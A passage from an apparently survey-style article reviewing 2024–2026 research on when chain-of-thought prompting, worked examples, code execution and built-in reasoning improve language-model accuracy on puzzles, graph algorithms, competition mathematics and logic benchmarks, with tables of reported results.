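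The best model depended on the puzzle. GPT-5 Pro stayed accurate on larger Checker Jumping puzzles than any other model did. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to solve the fourth level of a water-pouring puzzle, and DeepSeek V3.2 was the only one to solve the sixth level of Rubik's Cube. On River Crossing, where the 2025 models had done badly, both GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed accurate throughout.

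Answer length may help explain GPT-5 Pro's contrasting results. A satisfiability answer needs one value per variable, however hard it was to find, whereas a Tower of Hanoi answer doubles in length with each disk. Utsho and colleagues did not raise the token limit at higher levels, and they classed unfinished or unreadable answers as "collapse", so some of the failures they recorded may again have come from output length.

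They argue that a model which truly follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. A formula in their own paper contradicts this for Tower of Hanoi. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it solves an n-disk puzzle of 2^n − 1 moves with probability p^(2^n − 1), which drops sharply as disks are added even if p stays constant. Distinguishing pattern matching from a constant error rate would require comparing accuracy on the same early moves in small and large puzzles, as with Claude's results on 10 and 12 disks.

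### Nine prompts on small graphs

Puzzle studies mostly compared models with and without long reasoning. For graphs, Xu, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *GraphOmni*, varied the prompt as well. Their benchmark has 241,726 questions on six tasks, written in seven formats, such as a list of edges or a table of 0s and 1s. The nine prompts are:

- zero-shot and few-shot
- chain of thought, a description of a suitable algorithm, and direct instructions, each with and without examples
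- least-to-most prompting

The few-shot prompts contain five examples with simpler graphs than the one in the question, so the model has to do some length generalization. Easy graphs have 5 to 10 nodes, medium ones 10 to 20, and hard ones 20 to 30.

No prompt or format was best for every model. The table gives average accuracy on two tasks, with 95% margins. Breadth-first order lists the nodes reachable from a starting node, nearest first. The diameter is the largest distance between any two nodes.

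| Task and graph size | Phi-4 | Claude 3.5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first order, easy | 33.0% ± 7.3 | 91.4% ± 1.7 | 95.5% ± 0.8 |
| Breadth-first order, medium | 12.5% ± 3.2 | 68.3% ± 3.0 | 79.4% ± 2.1 |
| Breadth-first order, hard | 2.7% ± 0.8 | 26.8% ± 2.6 | 32.5% ± 3.9 |
| Diameter, easy | 42.8% ± 5.1 | 83.7% ± 1.3 | 98.9% ± 0.2 |
| Diameter, medium | 28.5% ± 4.1 | 71.2% ± 1.3 | 72.8% ± 1.8 |
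| Diameter, hard | 17.7% ± 3.0 | 56.7% ± 2.0 | 34.6% ± 2.8 |

Each task has roughly 15,000 easy questions, enough to bring sampling error below one point, so Phi-4's margin of 7.3 points must come mostly from differences between prompts and formats. On breadth-first order, its margin shrinks to 0.8 as the graphs grow, while o4-mini's widens from 0.8 to 3.9. The choice of prompt and format apparently mattered most to Phi-4 on small graphs and to o4-mini on large ones. Ceiling and floor effects would produce this pattern, since o4-mini was almost always right on easy graphs whatever the prompt, and Phi-4 was almost always wrong on hard ones. Because the margins combine the effects of prompts and formats, they can't show how much of the difference came from written steps.

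OpenAI's o4-mini is a reasoning model and Claude 3.5 isn't. On the diameter task, o4-mini scored 15 points higher than Claude 3.5 on easy graphs but 22 points lower on hard ones. The models come from different companies, so reasoning may not explain the reversal. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a reasoning model keeps its lead as graphs grow.

### Larger graphs, with and without reasoning

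*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison. Its benchmark, GrAlgoBench, contains 2,700 graphs of 8 to 160 nodes taken from real networks such as roads, flights and Wikipedia links. One of the models tested, Qwen3-8B, can run with its reasoning on or off.

| Qwen3-8B, average over nine tasks | 31–50 nodes | 51–80 nodes |
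|---|---|---|
| Majority answer right, reasoning off | 10% | 7% |
| Majority answer right, reasoning on | 63% | 27% |
| Gain | 53 points | 20 points |
| At least one sample right, reasoning off | 37% | 28% |
| At least one sample right, reasoning on | 87% | 58% |
| Gain | 50 points | 30 points |

The gain from reasoning was smaller on the larger graphs by every measure. For the majority answer, reasoning removed 59% of the errors on the smaller graphs and 22% on the larger ones, and the ratio of accuracy with reasoning to baseline accuracy fell from 6.3 to 3.9. Baseline accuracy was already low and hardly changed, so almost all of the decline in the gain came from lower accuracy with reasoning.

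At the same sizes, the gain didn't shrink for a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. On graph exploration tasks, its reasoning version scored 96% on the smaller graphs and 89% on the larger ones, while its ordinary version scored 87% and 79%, so the gain was 9 points and then 10. The graph size at which the gain starts to shrink evidently depends on the model, and for this one it may be more than 80 nodes.

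Most models fell below 50% once graphs had more than 120 nodes. Light-R1-32B dropped from 42% on graphs of 81 to 120 nodes to 9% on graphs of 121 to 160. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues traced the failures mainly to mistakes in carrying out single steps, poor recall of the graph, and redundant reasoning. They also found that the models spent much of their reasoning checking their own work, mostly without effect.

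Accuracy also fell when the researchers described the same graph in more words. A longer description adds no steps to the algorithm, so errors accumulating over a longer solution can't explain this decline. The decline supports the explanation that each step gets harder as the input grows, because the model has to find the same fact in more text.

Search may not be the main source of difficulty in these tasks. The researchers grouped them by the kind of algorithm that models tend to use: enumeration, which lists candidates; exploration, which follows paths and may have to back up; and greedy methods, which take the best-looking option at each step. At 31 to 50 nodes, Qwen3-8B scored 79% on enumeration, 69% on exploration and 40% on greedy tasks. The greedy tasks were the hardest although they need no backtracking, and the enumeration group included maximum clique, an NP-hard problem. Each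 group has only three tasks, so this isn't strong evidence. But a greedy method, such as building the network with the lowest total edge weight that joins all nodes, takes a long series of dependent steps, and the model has to compare many edges at each one.

### A gain that shrinks for one model and grows for another

*GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GT Bench, a September 2026 benchmark of 24 graph problems with every graph written in four formats. It shows that the same method can seem to help more or less on hard problems depending on the model. Changing only the format could raise accuracy on connectivity in sparse graphs from 60.5% to 89.1%. Tables of 0s and 1s worked best for dense graphs, and ordinary sentences for sparse ones.

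Chain-of-thought prompting made almost no difference to Phi-4. With it, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 52.1% on easy tasks and rose from 33.0% to 34.2% on hard ones. These differences are so small that they hardly amount to a trend.

Xu, Wang and colleagues then added what they call a graph theory agent. A small trained component picks the format for each graph. The model, whose weights stay the same, plans a solution, breaks it into sub-steps and carries them out.

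| Gain from the agent | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 15.6 points | 8.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1 points | 8.1 points |

This kind of help faded on harder problems for Phi-4 but benefited DeepSeek-R1 only on harder problems, so results from either model alone would be misleading. A ceiling effect probably explains the DeepSeek-R1 result. The model scored 99.0% on NLGraph, so it probably had almost nothing left to gain on GT Bench's easy tasks, but it still made mistakes on the hard ones and could improve there.

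Phi-4's smaller gain on hard tasks needs a different explanation, because its score of 33.0% was far from both ends of the scale. The agent removed 34% of its errors on easy tasks but only 13% on hard ones. This resembles the shortest-path results in NLGraph, where written steps also removed a much smaller share of the errors on hard graphs. On easy tasks, more than half of the 15.6-point gain came from rewriting the graph in a chosen format, and breaking the problem into sub-steps added the other 7.0 points, so the result isn't purely about reasoning.

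### Answers written as programs

A model can avoid most of the steps by writing a program and letting a computer run it. Lawsen asked several models for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials to give reliable percentages.

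This confirms that the models knew the recursive algorithm, but it is little evidence that they could carry it out, because the short function is a standard textbook program and the computer does the 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues chose not to allow tools for this reason. They wanted to measure reasoning, and compared allowing tools to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different abilities. Letting the model write code makes sense when someone needs a route planned, but the finished program doesn't show why written steps stop helping.

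The most systematic comparison of text and code is GraphGym, a benchmark from *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, August 2026). It has 202 tasks on graphs of 10 to 10,000 nodes, which take about 200 to 117,000 tokens to describe. The models include o4-mini, Gemma 4, Nemotron 3 and several from the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families. The benchmark measures the gain from code over written reasoning, but not the gain from chain of thought, because every prompt was zero-shot CoT.

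| Nodes | Answer in text | Program, graph in prompt | Program, graph in a file | Gain of file over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.7% | 77.9% | 77.7% | 11.0 |
| 100 | 38.8% | 52.3% | 74.3% | 35.5 |
| 1,000 | 19.8% | 23.1% | 71.4% | 51.6 |
| 10,000 | 10.4% | 14.2% | 46.3% | 35.9 |

When the graph is in a file and a program carries out the steps, the gain grows with graph size up to 1,000 nodes, because written reasoning fails and the program doesn't. The gain shrinks at 10,000 nodes, mainly because programs ran out of time or memory. For o4-mini, it rises from 2.4 points to 44.6 and then falls to 29.3. The 10,000-node results aren't strictly comparable with the others because they cover fewer tasks, as some graphs took too long to generate.

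Code helped much less when the graph was in the prompt, beating text by only 3.3 points at 1,000 nodes. Even a correct shortest-path program can give the wrong answer if the model copies the roads into it incorrectly, and on average the models extracted the graph correctly only 54.5% of the time. When their answers had to include this extraction as well as the algorithm, accuracy fell from 39.0% to 24.5%. The extraction failures are copying errors, like most of the errors in the 2022 addition experiments, and not mistakes in choosing or carrying out a graph algorithm.

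Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues also tried adding retrieved algorithms and worked reasoning to the prompt. This raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by about 21% for answers in text. It mostly helped with standard problems and hurt on less familiar ones posed as real-world situations, for which the retrieved material was often about the wrong algorithm. It lowered accuracy on average for answers written as programs.

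Models that write code solve familiar graph problems so well that these problems no longer distinguish strong models from one another. Xu, Wang and colleagues cite a method that writes and runs code and scores 92.7% to 99.9% on five earlier benchmarks. In GraphGym, the best models solved 97.8% of the standard problems on 10-node graphs by writing code, but 72.5% to 85.0% of problems adapted from programming interviews. Models can often solve a standard problem by calling a function from a graph library, while the interview problems require them to work out what to compute.

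## 2025 to 2026: worked examples given to models trained to reason

In its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek warned that few-shot prompting lowers the model's accuracy. It presented this as an observation, without scores with and without examples, so readers couldn't tell how large the loss was or which tasks it affected. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek ran its own evaluations of R1 without examples, and tests the effect of adding them on other reasoning models.

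A reasoning model writes out steps even without worked examples, so the natural baseline is the same model without them. The gain over that baseline measures only what the examples add, which depends on whether they supply a method the model already has, a format for the answer, or a rule found nowhere else in the prompt.

Hardly any of the evidence comes from models solving algorithmic problems with reasoning switched on. GraphOmni's results for o4-mini don't isolate the effect of the solved examples. The best-controlled tests of reasoning models use competition mathematics and science questions, while most tests on tasks closer to algorithms use models not trained to reason or switch reasoning off.

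### Competition mathematics and science questions

Wang and colleagues tested five models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Neither test is algorithmic. Three of the models were from the Qwen3 family. DeepSeek had trained the other two, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on R1's outputs.

The examples were about as good as a user could hope for. For each test question, the researchers searched 114,000 solved problems for the ones with the most similar wording and put these at the start of the prompt with R1's full reasoning. Accuracy fell for every model on both tests, and it fell further as they added more examples.

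| Examples in the prompt | Drop in accuracy, AIME 2025 | Drop in accuracy, GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roughly 6 to 16% | 1 to 5% |
| 3 | Up to 35% | 4 to 8% |

The two DeepSeek models had learned from reasoning of exactly this kind, so an unfamiliar style can't explain their drop. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, which makes one problem worth 3.3 points, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern because all five models moved in the same direction.

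A shortage of context space is harder to rule out. The reasoning in the AIME examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, and the context window held at most 32,000 tokens for the prompt and response together. Three average examples would take up more than 18,000 tokens and leave less than half the window for the model's own reasoning, while a model without examples had nearly all of it. Three examples as long as the longest one, which had 13,800 tokens, would not fit. The GPQA examples were about half as long on average, and the drops there were smaller. Some of the loss on AIME may therefore come from the model running out of tokens. A fairer comparison would give the model the same number of tokens for its own reasoning with and without examples.

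### Why a good example might mislead

Wang and colleagues propose two causes. A model may treat a similar-looking problem as the same problem and copy steps from the example, or it may fail to carry over the useful part of the method.

Wang and colleagues illustrate copying with an AIME problem about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The example in the prompt used the same digits but asked for two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model then concluded that the digits in the odd and even positions of its eight-digit number each add up to 18. They count this as a misapplied shortcut.

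The conclusion that the researchers single out as an error is correct. Divisibility by 22 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The digits add up to 36, so the difference must also be even, which leaves 0 or at least 22. Four different digits from 1 to 8 add up to between 10 and 26, so the difference can't exceed 16. It must therefore be 0, so each sum is 18. The model may have copied the number 18 without deriving it, and it may have gone wrong elsewhere, for instance by leaving out the requirement that the last digit be even.

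Their example of failed transfer is more convincing. In the prompt's example problem, no two people could sit next to each other, and the solution listed every pair of adjacent seats. In the test problem, which had 16 chairs, two adjacent chairs could be chosen but three in a row could not. The model should have listed the adjacent seats again and ruled out three in a row, but it applied the example's rule and ruled out every adjacent pair.

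These individual cases don't show how much each cause contributes to the drop in accuracy. A small experiment somewhat supports the idea of copying. The researchers let a model reason with one example in the prompt, then removed the example and had the model answer from the question and its reasoning alone. Accuracy was higher than with the ordinary one-example prompt but still lower than without examples, so most of the drop presumably arose during the reasoning.

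### Turning an example into advice

Wang and colleagues also tried a remedy called Insight-to-Solve (I2S). The model compares the worked example with the new question, notes which techniques should carry over, and then solves the question with those notes but without the worked solution in view. A longer version, I2S+, has the model criticize and revise its reasoning up to three times.

I2S raised accuracy above the baseline without examples, but it also uses more computation. The researchers therefore compared it with majority votes over 3 or 32 independent answers generated without examples.

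| Model (AIME 2025) | One answer, no example | I2S | Majority of 3, no example | I2S+ | Majority of 32, no example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 41.3% | 39.3% | 42.7% | 44.7% |

I2S beat the vote of three by 1.3 to 2.7 points, which is less than one AIME problem. I2S+ lost to the vote of 32 for all three models, although on GPQA it beat that vote for two of them. So the remedy seems to prevent the harm, but most of its gain could come from the extra attempts and checking. Measuring what the example contributes would require running the same stages with an unrelated example or with none.

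GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, rose from 34% to 48% on AIME, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points. That difference is what one would expect if I2S helps mainly by making a model work for longer.

### Examples that set the answer format

By 2025, ordinary models had also stopped benefiting from worked solutions to mathematics problems. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested the Qwen2.5 family and other open models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Neither benchmark is algorithmic in the sense used here. All the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment compared zero-shot CoT with few-shot CoT.

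The examples seemed to help on GSM8K because of a grading error. Common grading programs take the last number in a response as the answer. Without examples, the models put their answer in a box, as instructed, and the programs often picked out a different number. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the grading, the prompt without examples did better than all the others in that comparison.

They then blanked out parts of the examples while keeping the faulty grading. Accuracy declined as they removed more, but even a bare "So the answer is" helped somewhat, and accuracy fell back to the zero-shot level only when they removed that phrase too. An example with no problem or solution can't teach a method, so it must have helped by setting the format. The same kind of effect inflated the gain in Kojima and colleagues' 2022 coin-flip test.

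With correct grading, adding eight examples from the training data left the stronger models' scores about the same or lowered them, whichever of several methods the researchers used to select the examples. The few gains on GSM8K were about 0.2 points. Examples with better solutions, written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max, mostly didn't beat the zero-shot prompt either, though six examples from Qwen2.5-Max helped the largest model on MATH. That model did as well when the researchers replaced half the words in its examples with "XXX", which suggests that it made little use of the examples.

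Older and weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, still gained from examples when answers were graded correctly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these models lack reasoning patterns that newer ones acquired in training. This would also explain why worked examples helped so much in 2022.

### Logic problems at two levels of difficulty

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used ProverQA, a set of logic problems that comes closer to an algorithmic task. Each problem gives facts and rules, such as "Alice is diligent" and "If someone is diligent, then they finish their work," and the model has to decide whether a further statement is true, false or uncertain. Harder problems need more steps of deduction. The prompts contained eight examples with written reasoning. Qwen3.5 ran with its thinking mode off, so the results are weak evidence of how a reasoning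 model would use the same examples.

| Model | Medium, without → with examples | Gain | Hard, without → with examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% → 72.9% | 15.6 | 53.0% → 57.8% | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.3% → 87.2% | 12.9 | 58.3% → 75.0% | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.0% → 88.3% | 5.3 | 56.5% → 74.5% | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.0% → 86.8% | 4.8 | 59.3% → 75.2% | 15.9 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 65.5% → 85.2% | 19.7 | 61.5% → 70.2% | 8.7 |
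| Gemma-4-31B | 90.2% → 91.5% | 1.3 | 87.3% → 85.9% | −1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% → 86.9% | 3.1 | 73.3% → 71.5% | −1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.0% → 92.1% | 3.1 | 82.0% → 87.1% | 5.1 |

Ordinary correct examples helped in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The average gain was about 8 points on both medium and hard problems. As on GT Bench, the trend varied by model, and the gain grew from medium to hard problems for four models and shrank for the other four.

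A ceiling effect explains part of the growth for the larger Llama model and both Qwen2.5 models, but it doesn't explain the two small losses on hard problems. Gemma-4-31B had the highest score without examples at both levels, so its result fits the view that strong models already have the method. However, Qwen3.5-27B was nearly as strong and still gained from the examples.

Some of the gains may come from the format. The prompt specifies a structured response with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer. If the grading program can't parse that structure, it may take the first thing that looks like an A, B or C as the answer. Models given eight correctly formatted responses would probably produce fewer responses that the program can't parse.

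The paper's title refers to examples that Qiu and colleagues altered by adding irrelevant facts, such as facts about a second famous musician when the problem concerned only the first, and by shuffling the order of the statements. The reasoning and answers in the examples stayed correct, and the test questions did not change.

Compared with clean examples, eight examples that all contained such distractions lowered accuracy on hard problems from 57.8% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 74.5% to 67.6% for Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-72B lost only 3.7 points, and Qwen3.5-27B lost 0.5. Larger models weren't always much less affected, as Llama-3.1-70B lost 5.3 points, nearly as many as the 8B version.

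The altered examples still worked better than no examples for every model on the medium problems and for five of the eight models on the hard ones. So one correct example can be worse than another, but this experiment gives only limited evidence that correct examples are worse than none.

### Rules that appear only in the examples

Examples matter most when the prompt doesn't state the task in any other way. Before reasoning models were common, Agarwal and colleagues showed in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could keep improving on tasks including planning and parity as the number of examples rose into the hundreds or thousands. They also found that long lists of problems without solutions could work well on reasoning tasks, which suggests that the model already had a method and only needed to recognize the kind of problem.

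In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied nine sets of tasks in which the model has to infer a rule from pairs of inputs and outputs. The rule may turn one list of numbers into another, change the colored cells in a grid, or translate sentences into an artificial language. These tasks resemble algorithmic ones because a program can check the answers, but the difficulty lies more in finding the rule than in carrying out a long procedure.

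Zheng and colleagues measured whether writing out steps helps a model use the examples it is given. They didn't measure what the examples add, because there would be no task without them. Across 16 ordinary models, direct answers were 5.1 points more accurate on average than answers with written steps. On the two sets where the researchers varied the number of examples from 3 to 15, the gap widened with more examples.

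To find out why, they had models write irrelevant text before answering, either Shakespeare's sonnets or a countdown from a large number. Accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer. Models seem to use examples less well when more text separates them from the answer. But on two sets of tasks, the filler lowered accuracy less than actual reasoning did, so the content of the reasoning must have lowered it too.

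The models were worse at finding a rule than at applying one they had been given. On MiniSCAN, a small translation task, they both found the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet 16.7% of their final answers after written steps were correct, so many correct answers followed a wrong statement of the rule. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model can pick up a pattern without being able to state it, and that a wrong explanation can then lead it away from a correct answer it would otherwise have given.

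Reasoning models did not clearly avoid this problem, even though they can propose a rule, test it on the examples and revise it. On three of the nine sets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, and DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, averaged 26.5%. R1 was 6.8 points worse than V3 on COGS, a language task, but 6.5 points better on RAVEN, a set of visual pattern puzzles in written form. The reasoning models o1-mini and QwQ-32B averaged 18.7% and 13.5%, below all four ordinary models in the comparison. These were early reasoning models, and newer ones may well do better.

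### Thirty-two examples of tracking a graph

The clearest recent gain on a graph task comes from Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. Each problem has a hidden map, such as a 4 × 4 grid with a different fruit at every node. The prompt lists 48 to 80 fruits in the order a random walk visits them, so consecutive fruits in the list are neighbors on the map. It then gives several pairs of fruits that are two steps apart in the same direction, and the model has to make the same move from a new fruit.

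One example is a complete solved problem of this kind, with the fruits in different places. It can show how the list and the pairs are related, which the prompt never explains in words, but not where anything is on the new map.

More examples raised accuracy for three Qwen3 models on all five map shapes, and examples helped even when their maps had a different shape from the one in the question. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 examples. But Matsutani and colleagues had turned off its reasoning and limited its replies to 16 tokens, so they measured how much examples help the model answer without reasoning.

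A shortcut also accounts for a large part of the gains. On the 4 × 4 grid, each prompt gives six pairs, and no fruit appears in two of them. The pairs and the fruit in the question use up 13 of the 16 fruits, leaving three possible answers. A model that rules out those 13 can guess correctly 33% of the time without using the map.

The researchers tested for this by shuffling the list, which removes the information about which fruits are neighbors. The Qwen3 models did almost as well with the shuffled list, so they seem to have relied mostly on elimination. GPT-6.1-Terra and two other commercial models did clearly worse, so they must have used the map too. The commercial models also chose correctly among the three remaining fruits more often when given more examples.

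The examples apparently led the Qwen3 models to use information they already had. Matsutani and colleagues trained a simple program to identify neighboring fruits from a model's internal numbers. It worked about equally well with no examples and with 32, so the models had already built a map of some kind from the list alone. The researchers then erased the information about neighbors and compared the effect with that of erasing something unrelated. Relative to that control, the correct answer generally lost more of its probability in prompts with 16 examples than in prompts with none.

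### A description in place of examples

If examples help mainly because they carry information, a precise description should be able to replace them. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, November 2026) measured a description's value as the number of extra examples that would reduce a model's error by the same amount. The measurements were made with reasoning on and off.

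Their task for language models is a short statistical calculation, neither an algorithmic problem that grows in size nor competition mathematics. The prompt lists a few numbers that scatter around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 60, and the model has to predict the next one. The description gives an estimate m of the mean and a standard deviation τ for that estimate. If the n numbers in the prompt have the average ȳ, the best prediction is

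(c m + n ȳ) / (c + n), where c = 60² / τ²

So the description counts for about as much as c examples. If τ is 10, c is 36, and an estimate of 510 with four examples that average 540 gives a best prediction of 513. If τ is 30, c is 4, and the same estimate and examples give 525.

For c = 36, the description was worth 34.6 examples to an ideal predictor. Without reasoning, none of the five models tested got a third of that value. With reasoning, four of six models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B) came very close to the ideal predictor's error. For some models, the two conditions also differed in software or settings, but Opus 4.6 showed the same contrast when only the reasoning changed.

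Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the models used the stated standard deviation or did well simply because the estimate was accurate. They gave equally accurate estimates but stated a standard deviation of 30. The description's value fell to 13.7 examples for the ideal predictor and to between 11 and 14 for GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B with reasoning. So these models were weighing the description against the examples in roughly the right proportion.

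This result may help explain why examples often add little for a reasoning model. If the prompt already describes the task precisely, the model can work from the description, and examples repeat information it already has. A shortest-path problem is an extreme case, because one sentence defines the task completely and the model learned suitable algorithms in training.

Examples become valuable again when the description may be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues told the models that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, which was the true rate. The description's value to the ideal predictor fell from 34.6 examples to 5.0, and nearly all of that remaining value came from checking the description against the numbers in the prompt. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched the ideal value, and Claude Haiku 5.5 reached about two-thirds of it. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6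 got a value of only about one example. Reasoning made the models better at using examples here, unlike in the rule-finding tasks of Zheng and colleagues, probably because the prompt stated everything needed for the calculation and the models didn't have to discover a rule.

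## 2024 to 2026: how the choice of baseline changes the measured gain

Solved examples often add little to a reasoning model because it writes out steps without them. The same behavior can lead researchers to underestimate the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. If a model reasons when the researcher wants a direct answer, the baseline already includes part of the benefit.

### Two surveys of the gain

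Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, from 110 papers at three 2024 conferences. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks (a category that includes coin flips and shortest paths), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. They also ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions themselves:

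| Kind of question (zero-shot, mean of 14 models) | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning (in everyday language) | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

Even on knowledge questions, the gain came largely from calculation. For 11 of the 14 models, more than half of the gain on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects, came from the roughly 10% of questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response.

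Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out which of the two the steps help with. The model first wrote a plan, as a short program or a set of logical formulas. It then answered directly from the plan, worked through the plan in writing, or handed it to a solver such as a Python interpreter.

| Llama 3.1 70B, few-shot | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
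| Direct answer | 39.1% | 12.8% | 50.0% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2% | 15.8% | 53.5% |
| Chain of thought | 96.1% | 47.8% | 67.5% |
| Plan, then written steps | 94.7% | 49.7% | 65.5% |
| Plan, then solver | 94.4% | 68.0% | 91.7% |

A plan alone added about 3 points. Most of the gain came from carrying out the plan in writing, and a solver did this much better than the model on two of these three sets. The solver had no advantage on ordinary GSM8K, where the model could do the arithmetic, or on a second logic set, where 16.7% of the model's plans failed to run.

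GSM8K-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers, so comparing the two comes close to testing the effect of problem size. In the zero-shot runs, the average gain shrank from 52 points to 31, and it shrank for all 14 models, even though average direct accuracy also fell, from 32% to 13%. Models reasoning without being asked probably doesn't explain the smaller gain. Sprague and colleagues found that on both sets, every model's direct answers began on average within the first 57 characters of the response, which leaves little room for a calculation. But the larger numbers seem to have done more than lengthen the arithmetic, because Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy still fell from 94.4% to 68.0% when Python did the calculations, perhaps because some questions make little sense with the new numbers.

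*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, asking each science question 25 times. "Think step by step" raised the average accuracy of non-reasoning models by between 4.4% (for GPT-4o-mini, which could be chance) and 13.5% (for Gemini 2.0 Flash). It also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right all 25 times fell by 17.2%. Among reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9% and o4-mini 3.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%. Their responses took 20 to 80% longer with the prompt.

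The reasoning models already had built-in reasoning, so the added instruction helped less. The ordinary models didn't always provide a baseline without reasoning either. When Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction about how to answer, many of these models wrote a short chain of reasoning by default.

### Requested and forced answers

Models often reason even when the prompt forbids it. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much this matters by comparing three conditions:

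- For chain of thought, the prompt includes "Let's think step by step."
- For a requested answer, the prompt asks for only the final answer, without any working.
- For a forced answer, the researchers also write the opening of the answer into the model's reply, then cut the reply off after at most 16 more tokens.

A review of 20 published comparisons with a direct-answer baseline found that in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from reasoning. The same paper's experiment used a main panel of 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, with any built-in reasoning switched off. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks), and each condition used 24 randomly drawn prompt templates.

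Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens. On average, 43% of a model's requested answers were long on both mathematics sets, and 32% were long on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. One Qwen3 model answered a question about dividing 10 by 2/3 with 84 tokens that included its working, although the prompt had asked for no working. When the researchers began the answer for the model, it wrote 12 tokens and got the question wrong.

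Length alone doesn't prove that a model was reasoning, so the researchers used Claude Opus 5 to check 2,525 requested answers for at least one step toward the answer that the question didn't already state, such as a calculation. They didn't give Claude the correct answer or the name of the model that wrote each response. Claude found such a step in at most 1% of the short answers, but in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added words, for instance by restating the question. Claude's ratings agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the two raters agreed with each other.

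On the MATH-500 questions where the request produced long answers, those answers were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chain-of-thought answers. Rewording the request changed how often models reasoned. In every model where w moved by at least 20 percentage points, requested accuracy rose with it, while forced accuracy stayed flat. A third of the answers were still long when models were told "Do not show any working under any circumstances".

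Forcing an answer by starting the model's reply can change more than the amount of reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave long replies to only 4% of MATH-500 questions when asked for just an answer, yet it scored 36.2% with these requested answers and 50.7% with forced ones. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) started the answers of four models but let the replies run on. Some replies contained reasoning inside the answer box, and others gave an answer, explained it and then revised it. When the researchers scored only the first boxed answer, accuracy on open-ended mathematics was 51 points lower than with built-in reasoning simply switched off. The 16-token limit therefore matters as well as the opening words.

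### A gain of 2.7 points or 16.0

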